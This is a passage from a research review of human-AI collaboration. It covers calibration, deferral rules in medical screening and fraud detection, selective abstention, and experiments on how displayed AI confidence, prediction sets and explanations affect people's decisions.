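The bottom row shows that the score is calibrated. The physician's view is informative too, since 52% of patients are ill when the physician is doubtful and 88% when the physician is suspicious. But when the physician is doubtful, a higher score goes with a lower risk. This could happen if the model gives a score of 80% to a kind of shadow that old scars also produce, and the physician is doubtful because the patient's notes mention a scar.

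The best policy is to treat everyone except the 20 doubtful patients with a score of 80%, which gives 152 right decisions. But a physician who trusts higher scores more would not treat a doubtful patient at 60% and refuse one at 80%. That physician does best by treating everyone, which gives 140 right decisions.

The remedy is to calibrate the score separately for each level of the person's confidence, a form of multicalibration. Doubtful patients would then get scores of 60% and 20%, and suspicious ones 60% and 95%. Treating everyone above 50% now gives the full 152. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez want the true risk never to fall when the person's confidence and the model's both rise or stay the same, a property they call human-alignment. They prove that multicalibration achieves it and that some optimal rule then places more trust in higher scores.

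The remedy requires past cases at every level of the physician's confidence. The physician must also record a view before seeing the score, which helps oversight because it makes them form their own judgement. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's confidence drifts towards the confidence an AI displays, so the order matters.

The theorem is limited because it lets the person use only the strength of their doubt, not the reason for it. A physician who remembers that the doubt comes from a scar can discount the 80% without recalibration. The problem is worse for someone who can't tell which of their reasons the model has missed.

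Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea on 703 people with a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the color of a card drawn at random. They then saw a calibrated AI estimate and could change their guess. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards the players saw. When their first guess was not the best one, players in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess more often, by at least 15 percentage points. But biasing the cards also changed the players' own evidence. Another group saw cards chosen the same way as the worst-aligned group's but received multicalibrated AI estimates, and the gain was only about 2 points.

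People may also learn by trial and error how far to trust a model. Someone with three levels of confidence, using a model that can show 100 different values, would have to learn the right decision for 300 pairings. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that under perfect alignment, the best rule uses one cut-off on the model's number for each level of the person's confidence, so the person has to learn only three cut-offs. This result assumes that the person always finds out the right answer afterwards, but a fraud analyst who declines a purchase does not always learn whether it was fraudulent.

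### The No Free Lunch theorem

Multicalibration uses records of how the two parties' judgements jointly relate to outcomes. Without such records, calibration guarantees very little, as Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) showed in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They consider two or more parties who each give a calibrated probability for a yes-or-no question, and a fixed rule that combines those probabilities into one answer. They call a rule reliable if, in every possible situation, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate party. They proved that every reliable rule follows the same party on essentially every case.

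An invented example based on their proof has 240 patients:

| Patients | Truth | Physician's probability of disease | Model's probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Ill | 60% | 30% |
| 30 | Ill | 30% | 60% |
| 20 | Healthy | 60% | 0% |
| 20 | Healthy | 0% | 60% |
| 70 | Healthy | 0% | 30% |
| 70 | Healthy | 30% | 0% |

Both parties are calibrated. For example, the physician gives 50 patients a 60% chance of being ill, and 30 of them are. Either party alone is right about 190 patients if it calls a patient ill when the probability is above 50%. A rule that follows whichever party is more confident calls everyone healthy and is right about only 180. Averaging the two probabilities has the same result, as does selective automation in which the model decides whenever it is at least 65% confident and the physician decides the rest.

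The theorem therefore limits automatic combination as much as human judgement. A hospital can't avoid this limit by having a formula or a confidence threshold do the merging instead of the physician.

The exception is when a calibrated party gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. That party is then always right, whatever the other believes, so a rule can safely follow it. Peng and colleagues suggest that one party normally decide and the other override only obvious errors. A probability of 95% is not enough, because a party that gives it is right in 95% of all such cases but may be right much less often in those where the other party disagrees.

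The theorem concerns guarantees, so a rule that fails in some possible situation may still work well in a particular hospital. The theorem also counts only right and wrong answers. If performance is instead measured by the squared error of the probabilities, averaging the parties' probabilities never does worse than the worst party.

Peng and colleagues identify two conditions under which combination succeeds. One is independence, as when many jurors vote separately and the majority is more accurate than any one of them. The other is learning from joint records, as in learning to defer. In the example, such records would show that the patient is always ill when one party gives 60% and the other 30%, and a rule based on these records would be right about all 240 patients.

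*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) also uses data on both parties, but its method outputs a set of possible answers. Two thresholds determine which answers enter the set, and the method aims to keep correct answers that the person already had.

### What the model adds

Joint records are often missing when a model or a task is new. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a rational person who is unsure of a model's accuracy can still be certain to gain from it. In their main setting, where errors follow a bell curve and the measure is squared error, the person can do so only if

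γ < δ × (share of the variation in the person's own estimate that is noise).

Here γ is the highest covariance (a measure of how far two quantities move together) that the person thinks possible between their own errors and the model's, and δ is the lowest they think possible between the model's estimate and the truth. If their errors are unrelated or tend in opposite directions, any positive δ is enough to guarantee a gain. If the person and the model tend to make the same errors, the model has to be better, or the person worse, before a gain is certain.

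Byun and Wilder then compared people's predictions with those of language models on forecasting and social-science questions, and found that the errors were positively correlated. Telling the model to focus on factors that others may have missed weakened the correlation but did not reliably remove it. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves the stricter result that no way of combining the two parties beats the better one once the correlation between their errors exceeds a critical level.

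A designer who has data on both people's decisions and a model's predictions can measure what the model would add. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares the best decisions possible using people's past decisions alone with the best possible using those decisions and the model's predictions. A model's accuracy is a poor guide to this difference. In an experiment, 421 people estimated house prices with one of two models, whose average errors were 14.3% and 14.5%. The first used two features that the researchers had disguised so that participants could not interpret them. The second used only features that participants could understand, so it had less to add.

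The first model reduced participants' errors by 6.2 percentage points and the second by 6.0. The gap widened when the display also highlighted the features through which the model added to what people knew, with reductions of 6.9 and 5.3 points. The researchers built the task so that one model could help more, but the result suggests people make better use of a prediction when they can see which part of it is new to them.

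People can also leave most of a model's information unused. Guo and colleagues analyzed data on detecting deepfakes, which are videos faked with AI. The model's predictions carried about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's unaided judgements carried about 15%. The judgements of people who had seen the model's predictions carried only about 30%.

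## Simulations of deferral on recorded human decisions

Researchers can estimate how a deferral rule would perform before anyone works with it, provided they have people's past decisions and a model's answers on the same cases. The usual method has four steps:

1. Collect cases with a known outcome, along with the decision that a person made on each one without AI.
2. Run the model on the same cases and store its answers and confidence scores.
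3. Use part of the data to choose a deferral rule, such as a confidence threshold.
4. On the rest, take the model's answer for each case the rule keeps and the person's recorded answer for each case it defers. Then score the combined answers against the outcomes.

*Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* gives a simple example, using 122,969 examinations from BreastScreen Norway, where two radiologists read each mammogram independently. An AI system scored every examination from 1 (low suspicion of cancer) to 10 (high), and the researchers calculated the results of 11 ways of dividing the work. Two of them appear below.

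| Rule | Women recalled for more tests | Cancers found at screening |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists read everything | 3.2% | 0.61% |
| Software clears scores 1–5, radiologists read the rest | 2.6% | 0.60% |
| Software clears scores 1–9, radiologists read the rest | 1.2% | 0.53% |

Clearing scores 1–5 would halve the reading and miss about one more cancer per 10,000 women. Clearing scores 1–9 would miss about eight more.

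Records like these are suited to simulating selective automation. They don't include how a radiologist would respond to a model's prediction, so they provide no direct estimate of results under full display, or in the confident cases under withholding, where the radiologist also sees the prediction.

### Mammography and tuberculosis screening

A model can improve a team's accuracy even if it is less accurate than the people on the team. AuntMinnieEurope's *Why radiologists and AI must work together on breast cancer screening* describes a 2022 study in which Leibig and colleagues simulated deferral using nearly 1.2 million mammograms from eight German screening sites. At two sites reserved for testing, the model alone caught 84.6% of the cancers and the average radiologist caught 87.2%. When the model decided only the examinations it was certain about and the radiologists' recorded decisions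 were used for the rest, the combination caught 89.8%. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, also rose by one percentage point. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that developed the software.

The German rule used only the model's certainty. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system that also accounts for how well clinicians perform. CoDoC leaves the model unchanged because a hospital usually can't retrain a commercial product. It needs only the model's score, the clinician's decision and the true result for each past case.

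For each score, CoDoC estimates how often the clinician and the model are right, separately for ill and healthy people. It weights the two groups according to how much the hospital values sensitivity (the share of ill people flagged) over specificity, and defers to the clinician at the scores where the clinician's weighted result is better. Few people in a screening programme have cancer, so it smooths the estimates across neighboring scores.

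The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. Deferred cases went to the standard British procedure of two readers, with a third opinion if needed.

| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set to favor sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to favor specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

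The last setting is the clearest success. It means about 200 fewer false alarms than two readers and no fewer cancers found, while the number of readings per woman falls from 2.1 to 0.7. (The abstract puts the cut in false alarms at 25%, but these specificities imply about 20%.)

The setting that favors sensitivity is harder to judge. Dvijotham and colleagues count its specificity as "non-inferior" because it dropped by one percentage point and their statistical test allowed a drop of up to five. In this group of women, the setting gave about 250 more false alarms and found 14 more cancers.

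Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that screen chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, using X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka. CoDoC raised specificity for three of the systems by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, with a radiologist reading roughly one X-ray in three or four. It did not improve the two most accurate systems.

To see whether a better rule could have beaten the model alone, the researchers let CoDoC defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores and tuned it on the test cases themselves, which would normally be cheating. Even then, it did barely better. Radiologists may still have been right about some X-rays that these systems misread, but the systems' scores did not indicate which ones. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before it pays for a deferral system.

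These models date from 2022 or earlier, so their accuracy figures are out of date. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) summarizes a newer Dutch simulation that also found savings in work. Its model produced a probability of cancer and a separate estimate of uncertainty. The researchers chose thresholds on half of 41,469 examinations and tested them on the other half. Using the model's answers for the 38% of examinations where its uncertainty was low left the results almost unchanged. The simulated programme found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for two radiologists, and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000, compared with 23.9.

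The model confidently missed one cancer that the original screening had found. The first radiologist had also seen nothing suspicious, but the second had seen something, and arbitration led to the woman's recall. Under the simulated rule, no radiologist would have seen her mammogram. Software alone would also have made 19% of the decisions to recall a woman.

### Scores that cover only the cases a model keeps

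Some studies evaluate a deferral system without using any human decisions. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) trained 50 networks to make the same diagnosis. They fed the 50 outputs and two measures of uncertainty into another network, which either gave a diagnosis or deferred. For comparison, they trained a standard learning-to-defer network that had no information about uncertainty.

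The performance measure is the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive diagnoses that are correct and has a maximum of 1. The table shows how many patients each method had to defer in order to reach the same score.

| Diagnosis | F1 without deferral | F1 with deferral | Deferred, standard method | Deferred, with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.74 | 0.88 | 55% | 38% |
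| Any of a list of other illnesses | 0.70 | 0.82 | 54% | 49% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 0.84 | 0.96 | 69% | 36% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.63 | 0.84 | 75% | 51% |

The score of 0.96 for pleural effusion covers only the patients the model kept. To score all patients, Liu and colleagues assumed that every deferred patient receives the correct diagnosis. This assumption can change which method looks better. Both methods were right about 96% of the patients they kept. If clinicians are always right, the standard method has the higher overall accuracy, 98.8% against 97.4%, because it defers more patients. If clinicians are right 80% of the time, the newer method is more accurate, 90% against 85%.

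To balance the data, Liu and colleagues also removed many patients without heart attacks. Heart attack patients made up about 11% of the original discharge summaries but 45% of those in the study. If the patients the model kept had the original mix, the same sensitivity and specificity would give an F1 score of about 0.58 instead of 0.88.

Their result on confident errors does not depend on either choice. Liu and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that defers a patient when the 50 networks disagree on the diagnosis. On both X-ray tasks, the networks agreed on every patient's diagnosis, even when it was wrong, so the rule deferred no one. Agreement among similar networks is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

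Deferral normally leaves the person to decide without help. Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, objected to this and proposed that the machine write guidance while a person makes every decision. Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, combined such guidance with selective automation. In their guided deferral system, a language model processes reports of spinal MRI scans, decides the clear cases and passes on the uncertain ones. With each uncertain case, it gives a probability and its best reasons for and against a diagnosis. In one example, the reason for the diagnosis was that the report described a narrowed opening pressing on a nerve, the reason against was that the report never named the condition, and the probability was 60%.

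The system was 99.7% accurate on the cases it kept, averaged over all possible deferral rates. However, about 95% of the labels were negative, so a program that always answered "absent" would be about 95% accurate. The system used a small language model derived from Llama 2, which is now several generations old.

Strong and colleagues also ran a pilot on the 30 most uncertain cases with 20 biomedical researchers who were not spine specialists. Participants answered first. If their answer differed from the model's, they saw the guidance and could change their answer. All 20 became more accurate, and on average they did better with guidance than the model did alone.

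The pilot tests a narrower design than sending guidance with a case. Participants formed their own judgement before seeing the guidance, which gives some protection against automation bias. They saw it only when they disagreed with the model, so it could not help when both were wrong. No group took a second look without guidance, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look itself.

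### Deferral when the data change

A deferral rule tuned on one hospital's records may fail at another. Dvijotham and colleagues tested this by moving one of their mammography models to an American screening centre whose patients it had not been trained on, and the model became less accurate. After the researchers retuned CoDoC on local cases, it could raise sensitivity by 6.9 points over the local radiologists or specificity by 3.2 points, with 55% fewer readings. The sensitivity gain is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.2 points). As few as 40 local cases were enough for some improvement, but a hospital has to know the true outcomes of those cases, which took 39 months in the English study.

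Fraud changes faster, because fraudsters adapt to whatever the system catches. Leitão and colleagues add that analysts also change as they learn, so old estimates of their accuracy go out of date. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, Alves and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system should switch between deferral policies according to how uncertain it is. The team, which includes researchers at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, reports that two such methods outperformed the best existing ones in fraud detection and were better calibrated.

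Pearson (2024), in a master's thesis also called *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, explains how such a switch can work. The system learns where fraudulent and legitimate bank account applications from the past usually fall in the data. It sets a cut-off for each class so that a chosen share of ordinary cases, say 2%, falls outside. A new application that fits neither class counts as unfamiliar and goes straight to an analyst, because the system's estimates of who is more likely to be right are unreliable for such cases as well. The system uses learning to defer for the rest. The same check also shows when the data have changed, for example if 20% of a batch is unfamiliar instead of 2%.

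The thesis reports the largest advantage when the data change. But its applications were synthetic, its analysts were computer-generated, and it simulated change by adding noise. *FiFAR* (2023), a dataset for research on fraud and deferral, also contains 50 synthetic analysts, because adequate public data are scarce. Such tests can't establish that real analysts handle unfamiliar fraud better than a model does, though that is the reason for sending it to them. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) also sends unfamiliar cases to a person, but it tunes how unusual a case must be before it is sent, since the algorithm may still do better on cases that are only slightly unusual.

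A check for unfamiliar cases can also miss fraudsters who learn to imitate ordinary customers, because their applications look familiar. Doku found that a count of past film ratings could not detect this kind of uncertainty, called contextual uncertainty.

Medical evidence on whether to base deferral on uncertainty measures or a learned rule is still tentative. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared the two on a large set of eye data, including cases unlike the training data. They expected uncertainty measures to work better on unfamiliar cases because these measures do not learn a deferral rule from one particular set of cases, and concluded that they "may be a promising choice".

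### Unequal abstention across groups

Abstention can raise a model's average accuracy while widening the accuracy gap between groups of people, as Jones and colleagues (2020) showed in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. The survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) links this effect to spurious correlations, cues that usually go with the right answer but do not cause it.

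In an invented example, a model has learned that patients with a chest drain usually have fluid around the lung. This cue gives the right answer for 900 patients and the wrong one for 100, such as ill patients who have no drain yet.

| | Right before abstention | Right among the answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Cue is correct | 810 of 900 (90%) | 686 of 700 (98%) |
| Cue is misleading | 60 of 100 (60%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
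| All patients | 870 of 1,000 (87%) | 716 of 760 (94%) |

The gap between the groups grows from 30 points to 48, but a hospital that checked only average accuracy would think the threshold was working, because the average rises by seven points. In the second group, the model is often most confident when the cue has led it to a wrong answer, so the threshold removes more correct answers than wrong ones.

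Jones and colleagues found that abstention can still work well if the model is equally accurate for each group before it abstains. According to the survey, their remedy is a training method that aims to make the model robust for every group. The deferral rule can also include fairness. Leitão and colleagues note that Madras and colleagues did this by penalizing differences in error rates between protected groups, but that several later methods left fairness out.

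Deferral can affect some groups of patients more than others. In the English mammography data, the model cleared healthy women over 70 less reliably than radiologists did. CoDoC had no information about age, but it deferred more of these women's cases and recovered much of the lost accuracy, though it did not overtake the radiologists. In the Dutch simulation, the model was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts, so more of their mammograms went to two radiologists. This could protect them if radiologists read such images better than the model, but deferral could harm a group whose cases people find hard. Jones and colleagues left the fairness of unequal coverage to future research.

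### What a simulation cannot test

Every simulation that uses recorded decisions assumes that people would decide a deferred case just as they did when no AI was involved. The radiologists in the records read each scan among their ordinary cases, without knowing whether software would be uncertain about it. After deployment, they would know, and the mix of cases they read would be different. In the Norwegian example, clearing examinations with scores of 1–5 would roughly double the frequency of cancer in those that radiologists read, from about 6 per 1,000 to about 12. The Dutch rule would hardly change this frequency, because cancer was about as common in the uncertain examinations as in the certain ones.

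Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed clinicians and the model read each case independently, and they call for prospective studies. The assumption could fail in either direction. Radiologists with fewer scans to read might take more care over each one, or they might read a deferral as a sign that the software had found nothing definite.

Small changes in behavior can matter because the team's advantage over the model comes entirely from the deferred cases. In the 1,000-scan example, selective automation beat the model alone by 60 scans. If the radiologists' accuracy on deferred scans fell from 80% to 70%, that lead would shrink to 20. Researchers can't tell from old records whether accuracy would fall, so they have run experiments with clinicians who know that the system has deferred.

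## Experiments in which people see the model's confidence

People rely on a model more when it shows high rather than low confidence, but seeing its confidence doesn't always improve their decisions. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) measured both effects. The 72 participants read eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They first gave their own answer, then saw information from a well-calibrated model, and then chose between their answer and the model's. The 40 cases came in equal numbers from five bands of model confidence between 50% and 100%.

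When participants could not see the model's confidence, they switched to its answer about equally often in every confidence band. When they could see it, they switched much more often if it was above 80% and seemed to switch less if it was below 60%. The pattern was the same for participants who had to hand a case to the model without seeing its answer.

Seeing the model's confidence did not make participants significantly more accurate. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cases on which the model was unsure were also hard for people. Participants were less accurate than the model at every confidence level, so they gained nothing by relying on their own answers when its confidence was low. High confidence rightly led them to follow the model, but they had seldom disagreed with it on those cases.

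If a model is more accurate than a person at every confidence level, and the person has no other way to spot its errors, the person does best by always copying the model, and the confidence figure doesn't help. The figure can help when the person is more accurate than the model at some confidence level, which is also when deferring cases to the person can help. The experiment could have missed a small gain, since only 36 people saw the confidence figure.

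### Better and worse models

Showing people a model's confidence can help when the model is good and do harm when it is bad. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) had 135 people sort distorted images into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and clock. Each participant classified 192 images, first alone and then with advice from one of three classifiers. One classifier was clearly worse than people, one about as good and one better. Some participants saw only the classifier's top choice. Others saw all its candidate answers, with darker green showing higher confidence.

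The confidence display cut the odds of a correct final answer by 23% (95% confidence interval 10% to 36%) with the worst classifier and raised them by 14% (2% to 28%) with the best. It made no significant difference with the middle one. Someone who would be right 80% of the time without the display would be right about 75% of the time with it in the first case and about 82% in the second.

The display also made people switch to the worst classifier's advice more often and to the best one's less often. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that people with the best classifier used its confidence to decide when to keep an answer they were sure of. The worst classifier was also the worst calibrated, so its confidence may have misled people, but the experiment can't separate the effects of poor calibration and poor accuracy. The green display also gave people several candidate answers to consider,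 which may account for some of its effect.

How much advice helps also depends on the person's own confidence. In *Why not both?* (2025), 112 people did another income task, on which they were about as accurate alone as the model. The researchers chose four equal groups of cases, based on whether people tended to be sure and whether the model was confident. Advice helped mainly when the person was unsure and the model was confident. This gain also appeared among participants who saw only the model's prediction, so it did not require showing the model's confidence. People who are unsure may rely on advice whether or not they see how confident the model is.

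When the person and the model were both confident, advice slightly lowered accuracy in the groups that saw confidence figures. The drop was significant only in the group that also saw explanations.

### Confidence that misleads

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, kept a model's accuracy fixed and changed only the confidence it displayed. In their first experiment, 126 people identified cities from photographs with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI displayed an average confidence of 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

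| Average confidence shown | Gain in accuracy from advice | Participants who recognized the miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 11.9 points | – |
| 80% (too high) | 7.2 points | 26% |

An error of ten points in either direction therefore reduced people's benefit by about 40%, and most of them did not notice the error. People followed more wrong advice when the AI was overconfident and rejected more correct advice when it was underconfident.

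Showing confidence does more harm when it is high for a wrong suggestion or low for a correct one. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered, saw the system's suggestion labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The researchers had scripted the suggestions, and half of them were correct.

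On eight puzzles, the label was helpful, showing high confidence in a correct suggestion or low confidence in a wrong one, and accuracy rose by 20 percentage points. On the seven puzzles with misleading labels, accuracy rose by only 2 points. Misleading labels harmed people mostly by making them reject good advice. With these labels, an index of how often people kept a wrong answer despite a correct suggestion was about 12 times as high as with helpful labels, while the index for giving up a right answer after a wrong suggestion was about three times as high.

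Fregosi and colleagues call the helpful labels "calibrated", but a model that is calibrated in the usual sense also gives misleading labels sometimes, and people would presumably respond to them as the participants did. All participants solved the same puzzles in the same order, so differences in the puzzles' difficulty may explain part of the gap.

### Exaggerating confidence on purpose

People often give good advice too little weight. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time, but only 49.8% of their own answers were right after they saw its predictions. The more confident they had been beforehand, the less often they switched to the AI's answer when it differed from their own.

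If people discount advice, a designer might compensate by overstating its confidence. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried this on four tasks: dating paintings, recognizing American cities, detecting sarcasm and judging incomes. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated before it was overstated. The advice was right on 78% to 90% of questions across the tasks, while people alone were right on 64% to 73%. Participants changed their response only about half the time they received advice.

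From these data, the researchers built a statistical model that predicts whether a person will respond to advice and by how much. They then used it to find the exaggeration that should lead to the best final answers, with a formula that works on the logarithm of the odds:

new log-odds = α × (original log-odds) + β.

If α and β are both 1, for example, a confidence of 60% becomes 80%, and 90% becomes 96%. The recommended answer and the ranking of cases by confidence stay the same.

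Vodrahalli and colleagues then gave new participants either the original or the exaggerated advice. Exaggeration improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a further test of two tasks with British participants, it raised final accuracy by an average of 5.2 percentage points (8.5 for paintings and 1.7 for cities).

Exaggeration helps most when the advice is accurate. The researchers' simulations predicted a gain of 3.1 points when the advice is right 85% of the time, but only 0.7 points when it is right 75% of the time. This may be why overconfidence did harm in the experiment by Li and colleagues, where the AI was right only 70% of the time.

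The method also weakens oversight, because it raises accuracy by making people less resistant to advice, right or wrong. According to the statistical model, confident wrong advice is the most likely to change a person's response, because most people start with the right answer. Vodrahalli and colleagues say that their method can mislead users and is not yet suitable for practical use.

### Learning to correct the numbers

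People may also learn to discount exaggerated confidence. Vodrahalli and colleagues never told participants whether individual answers were right, so participants had little chance to discover the exaggeration. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested what happens when people get feedback. Their 200 participants saw an AI's answer about which color of dot was most common, along with its confidence, and judged whether the AI was right. The dots were evenly split, so participants could learn only from the confidence figure and the feedback after each of the 50 trials. The AI was right half the time in every group.

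| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula much like the one used for exaggeration:

log-odds that the AI is right, as the person sees it = b + w × (log-odds of the stated confidence).

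Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is their sensitivity to its confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to how much the outcome surprised the person. At first, people took a stated confidence of 50% to mean that the AI was right about 65% of the time. After 50 trials with the overconfident AI, b had dropped so far that they took a stated 50% to mean that the AI was right about 13% of the time.

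A person who learns in this way could cancel the exaggeration completely by settling on w = 1/α and b = −β/α. If a designer always exaggerates by the same rule, the benefit should therefore fade as users gain experience, provided those users find out when the model was wrong.

People get less help in real work than they did in this experiment. The AI's confidence was so informative that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of cases correctly, and participants got feedback immediately, whereas a radiologist may wait months for it or never get it. Experience also can't make up for a confidence figure that hardly varies, like GPT-5.6-sol's.

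Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. Late in the experiment, 44% of the participants who saw it still performed poorly, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. This is a problem for a physician who should trust a higher score less in certain cases, which is the situation that human-aligned calibration is meant to prevent.

Warning people about miscalibration does not easily replace experience. In a second experiment with 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback during practice. About three quarters of participants with a miscalibrated AI now recognized the problem. But they also trusted its answers less, and those with the overconfident AI rejected more of its correct advice. Their final accuracy did not significantly improve.

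### Sets of possible answers

A single percentage describes only the model's first choice. A prediction set lists every answer that the model considers plausible, so a longer list indicates more doubt. Conformal prediction is a method for building such sets with a guarantee, for instance that they contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. With 99 past cases, it works as follows:

1. Take 99 cases with known answers that the model did not see in training.
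2. Give each case a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores and find the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new case, list every answer with a score of 0.85 or less, which means every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

If a model gives a scan a 70% probability of pneumonia, 20% of tuberculosis and 10% of cancer, the set contains pneumonia and tuberculosis. If it gives pneumonia 96%, the set contains only pneumonia.

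The guarantee holds because the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, so the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. That score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest old score. For n past cases and a permitted error rate α, the cut-off is the kth smallest past score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

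Researchers call this guarantee "coverage", which here does not mean the share of cases on which a model answers. It doesn't depend on how the model works, but it can fail if the data change. It is also an average over all cases, so the sets could contain the right answer 97% of the time for easy scans and much less often for hard ones.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested these sets on 450 people. Each person did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for about a fifth of a second, identifying the emotion in an online comment, or deciding what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. Participants worked alone, with the model's top three answers, or with a conformal set. The researchers matched the two kinds of list to contain the right answer about equally often.

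On every task, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with the top three answers, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. The conformal sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers, and helped most when they contained only one. In the emotion task, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with the top three.

The model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time on that task. People who saw conformal sets were more accurate than the model alone only on the photographs. On the other two tasks, they would have done better by copying the model's first choice, but the display didn't show which answer that was when a set had several. No group saw a single answer with a percentage, so the experiment can't establish whether sets are better than ordinary confidence figures.

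A set also leaves out how likely each option is. The set "pneumonia or tuberculosis" looks the same whether the model's probabilities are 70% and 20% or 45% and 45%. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way for a person to use a set is therefore not well defined, whereas decision theory has a clear account of how to use calibrated probabilities.

### Explanations and track records

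Explanations of a model's prediction have improved accuracy less than confidence figures have. In a second experiment by Zhang and colleagues, nine people saw how much each fact, such as age or occupation, had contributed to the prediction. They did not adjust their reliance to the model's confidence, and their accuracy did not improve. In *Why not both?*, explanations helped people understand the model better. People who saw them could more often identify the facts that most influenced the model's predictions and work out its prediction for a new person. But their decisions were no more accurate than those of people who saw only confidence figures.

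A display can also tell people how often the model was right on similar cases. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared this with other displays in an experiment with 272 people, who judged whether individuals earned more than $80,000. The researchers trained a second model, a decision tree, to sort individuals into groups by whether the main model tended to be right about them. The display showed the main model's accuracy for the matching group, such as 82.5%. They considered also showing the tree's reasoning, to explain where the main model goes wrong, but decided it would overwhelm participants.

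The main model was wrong on 8 of the 40 cases. The researchers chose these eight so that four were confident errors, where the model's confidence and its accuracy on similar cases were both higher than its overall accuracy of 80%. On the other four, both figures were correctly lower than 80%. The last two columns of the table compare the odds of following a wrong prediction with the odds among people who saw only the prediction.

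| What people saw | Right answers | Odds of following a confident error | Odds of following other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 1.9 | 0.6 |

People shown confidence figures averaged 82.5% accuracy, and people shown records on similar cases averaged 81.5%. Both averages were significantly above that of people with no AI and slightly above the model's own 80%. Telling people only that the model was 80% accurate had no significant effect.

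However, both of the successful displays made people more likely to accept wrong predictions that had high confidence. People who saw confidence figures had nearly three times the odds of accepting such a prediction. They still made better decisions overall because they also accepted more correct predictions and rejected more of the wrong ones that had low confidence.

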